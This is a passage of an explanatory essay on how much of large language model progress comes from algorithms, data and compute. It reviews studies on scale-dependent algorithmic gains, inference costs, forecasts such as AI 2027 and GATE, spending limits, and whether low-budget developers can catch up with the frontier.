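This is also why there is no single answer to how much progress came from algorithms and how much from compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets. That advantage grew far larger because developers used more compute, and the extra compute helped as much as it did because they had the Transformer. Any division of the credit has to assign this joint gain to either algorithms or compute.

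### How solid is the reconstruction?

The experiments were tiny. The largest LSTM run took about 10¹⁷ FLOPs, by the rule of six FLOPs per parameter per token, so the 2023 estimate extends the curve about 100,000-fold. Ho, discussing an earlier version with slightly different figures, described this as "heroically extrapolating". Gundlach and colleagues tested how sensitive the total is to the gap between the two exponents by changing that gap by 25 percent in each direction. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860 with the curves pinned to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs. LSTMs might also scale better with more careful tuning, which few researchers have attempted. The experiments are good evidence that the Transformer's lead grows with scale, but weak evidence for any particular total.

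The reconstruction also leaves more unexplained than Gundlach and colleagues report. They compare their 3,360-fold efficiency gain with Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain and find a 6.5-fold gap, but they count from 2012, whereas Ho and colleagues count from 2014. If the computing power needed had halved every eight months from 2012 to 2023, the gain would be about 93,000-fold and the gap about 28-fold.

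One commenter objected that a factor of 2 is too low for mixture-of-experts models. These models need more training text per active parameter than ordinary Transformers, so giving both the same amount understates the gain. The commenter estimated that, with suitable amounts for each, the gain is about threefold if one-eighth of the network is active and sixfold if one thirty-second is. The main conclusion would still hold with a sixfold gain, which would raise the total to about 10,000 and lower the scale-dependent share from 88 to 78 percent.

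Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts that conclusion and takes it further. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, beyond the Transformer itself, amount to perhaps a tenfold gain, or about 30 percent a year. He regards the eight-month halving time as mostly an artifact of Ho and colleagues' method. As a check, he uses nanochat, a recent program that trains a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 for $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original in 2019. He suggests that the 600-fold saving could be the product of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from software tuned to the hardware, and 8-fold from better data. These are guesses chosen to fit the total, and Byrnes says he is no expert on the subject. His argument about the halving time also rests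 on Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, so it doesn't confirm them independently.

### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same collection of web text, so their experiments could not detect gains from better data. Beren Millidge had already argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data accounted for most of the progress. Patel and Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of recipe and text, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, six years of better data improved scores as much as 12 times the compute would have, while six years of better recipes matched 3.7 times the compute.

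Patel and Han's result is compatible with the finding about Transformers, because their oldest recipe, GPT-2, was already a Transformer. It also agrees with the finding that refinements since then have saved little compute. But the gains from recipe and data overlap. Multiplied together, they come to 44-fold, but when Patel and Han changed both, they measured an improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Gundlach and colleagues also found that gains overlapped when they combined components.

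Patel and Han doubt that the ratio holds for the largest models. A small network has little capacity to waste on bad text, so careful filtering helps it more. They also think the main value of better recipes was to keep very large training runs from failing, which a small experiment can't show. But Ho notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

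### Is there a "secret sauce"?

Companies may also have methods that they don't publish. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for them in the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, with a correction for guessing. They fitted this equation:

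log(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to it, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. A model that scores 50 percent, or odds of one to one, would rise to about 69 percent, and a model that scores 90 percent would rise to about 95 percent.

The period term measures progress that all developers shared. Between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024, that progress was equivalent to using 7.5 times as much compute. This is at least as fast as Ho and colleagues' rate. But all of the estimated gain came by the middle period, so projecting it forward would be risky.

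Differences between developers were larger. Microsoft used compute about 61 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek used it 2.3 times as efficiently. Within a single company, a model at the 90th percentile for efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

How much these advantages matter depends on which models one compares. Across all 809 models, compute explained only about a third of the variation in performance. At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance to compute. The table shows how they account for two changes, one between the best models of the first and last periods and one between small models with similar scores.

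| Contribution to the log-odds | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's advantage | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Specific to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |
| Change in score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |

The frontier result depends on a doubtful estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. OpenAI has not published the figure, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOPs, 40 times what FutureTech assumed for Claude Opus. If the true figure were a tenth of that, and the coefficient stayed the same, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, and the model-specific figure would change from −1.3 to −0.5. GPT-4.5 looks oddly inefficient in the table, as it would if its compute were overestimated. However, when Mertens and colleagues repeated the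 analysis without the models that relied on this source, compute remained the largest factor.

Small models can also look more efficient than they are. Developers often train them on the output of larger models, a technique called distillation, but researchers usually count only the compute used to train the small model. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute. Some of what the regression attributes to a company's skill therefore probably comes from compute that the company, or someone else, used earlier to train a bigger model.

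### The cost of running models

Developers pay for compute both to train a model and each time someone uses it. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tracked what it cost to run three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. Competition and cheaper chips explain part of that drop. To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host, so profit margins should be thin. The price still fell about 4.6-fold a year. After adjusting for hardware, they attribute the remaining decline, about threefold a year, to better algorithms. The 90 percent confidence interval on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, runs from 1.5 to 6.8.

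That estimate depends heavily on the choice of models. When they included every open-weight model, not just the best-value ones, the adjusted figure for GPQA Diamond was 0.85, meaning costs rose slightly. Progress at a fixed price was also slower than the rise in headline scores. Among the best-value models, about half of the improvement on GPQA Diamond coincided with higher spending per run, and the cost of running the top-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

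*The Price of Progress* finds nearly the same rate for using models as Ho and colleagues found for training them, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the two as measurements that agree. Byrnes thinks the match is a coincidence. He attributes the falling cost of use mainly to distillation, in which small models are trained on the output of the largest ones. The small models improve as the largest ones do, until a cheap model can do what once took an expensive one. If he is right, the saving depends on someone continuing to pay for the large models.

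### Reinforcement learning and reasoning

These training studies largely leave out the methods behind much of the recent progress. Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, to train models that reason at length before they reply. Gundlach and colleagues cover innovations only up to 2023. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models because they had no data on the compute those models use while reasoning. When they included the ten, training compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

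Epoch AI had previously estimated that early reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics tests by about as much as they would have with ten times the training compute. Counting such gains, Ho guesses that better algorithms and data together now cut the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Outsiders can't narrow that range much because developers publish too little about how much compute they use for reinforcement learning.

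## What do the findings imply for forecasts of AI progress and its spread?

If better algorithms help mainly at large scale, as FutureTech's experiments suggest, then a slowdown in spending on compute would slow algorithmic progress too. When a lab trains the same design every year with 4.1 times the previous year's compute, the design's advantage over an LSTM grows 63 percent a year. If the lab's budget stopped growing and only cheaper hardware added compute, at about 1.4-fold a year, the advantage would grow only about 12 percent a year on the same curve. Effective compute, measured against the LSTM, would then grow 1.6-fold a year instead of 6.7-fold. A forecaster who treated the 63 percent as a fixed annual rate would expect 2.3-fold growth.

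Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reach a similar conclusion about the tasks that AI models can complete. They use a measure from the evaluation group METR called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. In their theoretical model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Within two families of AI models, they found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. This supports the link between compute and task length, but it doesn't test whether algorithmic progress would slow as well, since models in one family share most of their methods.

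### The forecasts in dispute

Gundlach and colleagues think two forecasts need "critical corrections" because both assume smooth gains in training efficiency at any level of compute. One is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, in which AI systems soon take over AI research. The other is GATE (2025), an economic model of automation by Ege Erdil and others, mostly at Epoch AI.

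The criticism is only partly fair to GATE. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasting group behind AI 2027, algorithmic progress in GATE already depends on the compute available for experiments and for running automated researchers. A shortage of compute would therefore slow that progress. But GATE then multiplies training compute by a single figure for software efficiency, and scale dependence calls that step into question.

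A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* had already raised a related objection to the AI 2027 forecast. The critic found it implausible that after 2028 compute would keep growing 2.35-fold a year and algorithms 1.5-fold, half their earlier rates. One of the forecasters called the point plausible and the numbers "quick guesses", but said that changing them would barely affect the median forecast. That makes sense, because the median date for a superhuman coder was 2027 or 2028, before a slowdown could matter much.

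In December 2025, the group revised its model to allow for slower growth in compute, though software still accounts for most of the progress in most simulations. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group added the time and compute needed to train a new model before a better algorithm becomes useful, which made very fast progress less likely in its forecasts. It also estimated that AI had advanced 70 to 90 percent as fast as AI 2027 predicted. That is a respectable record for the scenario, but it does little to settle the dispute because compute kept growing throughout.

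The most direct reply comes from Anson Ho, a co-author of GATE, in Epoch AI's newsletter. He considers a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI software, which then speeds up further research. Economists of AI often measure the strength of this feedback by a number r, where doubling the total research effort to date multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Ho thinks they understate r by assuming that efficiency improves threefold a year, when he now guesses tenfold, but overstate it by crediting researchers with gains that came from larger training runs. On balance, he now thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before, but he doesn't rule it out, partly because developers might improve training data without larger runs.

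Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* that scale dependence could support forecasts of either slow or faster algorithmic progress if compute stops growing. Using figures from an earlier version of FutureTech's study, it calculates that if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months from 2017 to 2025, rather than every seven. That suggests progress is slow whenever compute is fixed. But compute might stop growing at 10³² FLOPs, where researchers could find useful algorithms that nobody can test today, so the past may be a poor guide.

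If most algorithmic gains require large scale, capping the size of training runs would limit AI capabilities more effectively than earlier estimates implied, and governments would have less reason to restrict research. A plan to keep enlarging training runs while suppressing new algorithms would work less well, because large runs make good algorithms easier to spot. AI 2040, a proposal from the AI 2027 group, takes roughly that approach.

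### How long can spending keep growing?

In their post on the cost of training Claude Opus at different dates, Zach Brown and Alex Fogelson of MIT FutureTech estimate that spending on training a frontier model would exceed world GDP by 2040 if it kept growing at its current pace. Recent growth in training compute, divided by the improvement in hardware, implies that spending roughly triples each year. At that rate, it would rise from $105 million in 2026 to more than today's world output, about $130 trillion, in 13 years.

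Since that can't happen without extraordinary economic growth, they describe three possible futures:

- Transformative AI, meaning AI that can produce such growth, needs only a few more orders of magnitude of compute. Investors pay for the final push before the returns arrive.
- It needs more than that, but each generation of models earns enough to pay for a larger one. Spending slows to match revenue and still drives progress faster than better hardware alone could.
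- It is many orders of magnitude away, and larger models stop paying for themselves. Progress then has to wait decades for cheaper hardware.

So far, revenue has kept up with training costs. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites Epoch AI data showing that OpenAI's revenue has tripled each year since 2024, about as fast as those costs have risen. The AI 2027 group says Anthropic's annualized revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years, but expects it to grow five- to sevenfold a year from now on. For now, these figures are evidence against the third future. They don't show which of the first two is more likely, and they measure revenue rather than profit.

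Physical capacity may become a limit before money does. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If the largest training runs keep growing 4.1-fold a year, each one's share of capacity will double about every 18 months, and a run that used a tenth of the total would need all of it in about five years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that individual labs may be able to increase training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips, but that growth must eventually slow. Epoch AI expects AI progress to slow with it.

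### Can a small budget catch up?

The same diminishing returns that make the frontier expensive could help everyone else. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a frontier developer, whose spending grows every year, with a "meek" one that spends $1,000 on training each year. Both start with $1,000, which buys about 10²⁰ FLOPs. They assume this scaling law:

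L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^−0.155

Three growth rates then determine effective compute. Hardware efficiency improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, for both developers. The frontier developer's spending also grows 3.57-fold. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.92-fold a year and the frontier developer's 14-fold. The unavoidable loss of 1.7 cancels out, which leaves a difference between two decaying exponentials:

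loss gap after t years = 0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

The gap starts at zero. It widens while the frontier developer's loss falls faster, then narrows as that developer runs out of avoidable loss to remove. The meek term decays at a rate of 0.155 × ln 3.92, or 0.212 a year, and the frontier term at 0.155 × ln 14, or 0.409. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak:

t = ln(0.409 / 0.212) / (0.409 − 0.212) ≈ 3.3 years

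At that point the frontier developer spends about 70 times as much as the meek developer, and its model's loss is 0.20 lower. By year ten the frontier developer spends about $340 million a year, and the difference in loss has fallen to 0.09.

A difference of 0.09 can still matter. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson give a formula for how much text an ideal observer needs to tell which of two models predicts better, with a 5 percent chance of error. With their values, the observer needs about 13 tokens at the peak and 30 in year ten, so the two models are still easy to tell apart. The scaling law also describes how well models predict a fixed body of human text. Developers now use reinforcement learning to teach models skills that such text doesn't contain, and the paper leaves open whether the result would hold for those skills.

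Most people want to run a good model, not train one, and the paper predicts that the models they can afford to run will catch up with the frontier faster than models trained on a fixed budget. It assumes that the size of model a user can run for a fixed price grows ninefold a year. Developers enlarge the training data along with the model, so a model ten times larger corresponds to about 100 times the training compute. The best model available at a fixed price therefore improves quickly until it reaches the frontier. On MMLU-Pro, the gap between the best model overall and the best one priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens shrank after 2023–2024. The evidence on training is weaker. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson used models with seven billion parameters as a stand-in for a fixed training budget, and found that their gap to the frontier was steady or growing.

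### Measures with and without a ceiling

A gap on MMLU-Pro has to close eventually, because no model can score above 100 percent. Fogelson and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the earlier paper, prove that this holds for every measure with an upper limit, provided that more compute never lowers the score. Both developers approach the same limit, and the slower one gets there later. Without a limit, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than log log C, where C is compute. That is extremely slow, and many measures of practical interest grow much faster.

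They illustrate the difference with two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each stretch. The success rate can't exceed 100 percent, so the expensive model's advantage gradually disappears. The other wants to hand over the longest task the agent can do at an acceptable failure rate, and here the expensive model keeps its advantage.

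Both engineers may be using the same two models. Suppose a task has n steps, all of which must succeed, and the agent fails at each step with a small probability ε. The longest task it completes with probability q is about −ln(q)/ε steps. For a 50 percent chance of success, an error rate of 1 percent allows 69 steps and an error rate of 0.1 percent allows 693. An engineer who checks every step sees the success rate rise from 99 to 99.9 percent, while one who delegates the whole task can delegate tasks ten times as long.

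Fogelson and colleagues apply this to METR's time horizon, which they assume doubles every seven months at the frontier. Their meek developer matches GPT-4 in March 2023 and then advances along the same path at 55 percent of the speed. They call the results stylized estimates, not forecasts. Their formulas give these values:

| Date | Frontier time horizon | Meek time horizon | Frontier success on one-hour tasks | Meek success on one-hour tasks |
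|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes | 51% | 29% |
| March 2028 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% | 69% |
| March 2033 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 99.97% | 97% |

By 2033 the two models are nearly equal on one-hour tasks, but the gap between them on long tasks is wider than ever. One can do about seven years of a person's work, and the other can do less than two weeks' worth.

The right policy depends on which of these measures describes the harm or benefit in question. Some dangers have a threshold. For example, once a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon, further improvement may add little to the harm. Such a capability would spread to developers with small budgets, and rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOPs would no longer cover many of the models that have it. Export controls on chips would only delay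 a rival from acquiring it. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson describe a "governance window", in which only a few large developers have the capability and there is still time to design safeguards. After that, regulators would have to monitor far more developers or control something other than compute, such as data or algorithms.

The leading companies stay ahead where more capability always helps, as it may when attackers want to hit more targets or move faster than defenders. Regulators could then focus on those few companies, and export controls could hold a rival back for as long as they remained in force. The danger would be the companies' power to set the terms on which everyone else used the best models.

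### Do small developers share in better algorithms?

The 2025 paper assumes that the meek developer receives the full 2.8-fold yearly gain from better algorithms, and its result depends heavily on that assumption. FutureTech's later experiments found that small models gained far less than large ones, and its "secret sauce" study found that some companies use compute much more efficiently than others. At the opposite extreme, where only the frontier developer gets the gain, the meek developer's effective compute would grow 1.4-fold a year, from hardware alone, and the same formula would put the peak at 5.8 years.

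| Years | Frontier budget | Loss gap if both gain from algorithms | Loss gap if only the frontier gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 5.8 | $1.6 million | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 20 | $114 trillion | 0.01 | 0.30 |

The size of the gap and how slowly it closes matter more than the later peak. After 20 years the gap would still be larger than it ever was in the original case, and the frontier developer's yearly budget would be close to today's world output. Fogelson and colleagues reply that convergence needs only some shared progress, however slow. This is mathematically correct, but convergence could take longer than any policy is likely to last.

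Reality is somewhere between the two columns. Researchers publish many methods, and small developers can use distillation. The gap also depends on the scaling exponent. With the exponent of 0.093 that FutureTech later measured for Transformers, the gap would peak at 5.6 years even if everyone benefited fully from better algorithms.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models are the most visible test of how capability spreads. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that they trailed the best models by about three months on average. In its mid-2026 update, the AI 2027 group cited a gap of about four months for Chinese models, which include the strongest open-weight ones, but suspected that the true gap was larger because no Chinese model seemed to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were still some months behind.

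This lag is much shorter than the theory of meek models would predict. Under Fogelson and colleagues' assumptions, a developer that had kept to GPT-4's original training budget would have been about 20 months behind by December 2026, and would fall further behind each year. But the companies that release leading open-weight models have increased their budgets too, so they are not meek in this sense. Their short lag is good evidence that methods and capabilities spread quickly between well-funded companies, but weak evidence that a developer could keep up on a fixed budget.

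A steady lag also affects the two engineers differently. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, a model four months behind can handle tasks about two-thirds as long as the leader can. The gap is about 3 hours when the leader can handle 10-hour tasks, and 33 hours when it can handle 100-hour tasks. Someone who needs only a fixed level of ability waits a few months longer for it.

### When is it worth automating work?

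Thompson applies similar reasoning to jobs. In *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, a November 2026 article in Fortune, Damian Saccocio and Thompson argue that firms will give work to AI when it costs less than a person, which may be long after it becomes technically possible. Their group's earlier study of computer vision covered about 1,000 visual tasks in roughly 800 US occupations. At the prices firms then faced, automation would have paid off for work that made up only 23 percent of the wages they paid for these tasks. The price of building a custom system hardly depends on how much labor it saves, so a bread factory might use one to check for spoiled ingredients while a corner bakery would not. The 23 percent share should rise as systems get cheaper and automation pays off for smaller firms, and a general-purpose model sold by the token removes much of the initial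 cost.

Lower prices for AI do not reduce every cost, however. In FutureTech's 2026 study of text-based work, experienced workers evaluated AI output more than 60,000 times across over 6,000 tasks, and they judged the best models' work usable without changes about two-thirds of the time. Firms still have to find and fix the remaining third. If a task costs $1 in tokens and $5 in a person's time to check the result, a tenfold fall in token prices reduces the total only from $6 to $5.10. To save much more, the firm needs a model reliable enough to check less often, and Saccocio and Thompson say that going from "usually right" to "reliably right" is often the most expensive step. The study also found that AI was improving steadily across most tasks at once, which the researchers compare to a rising tide. They therefore expect automation to spread task by task and firm by firm rather than suddenly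 eliminate whole occupations.
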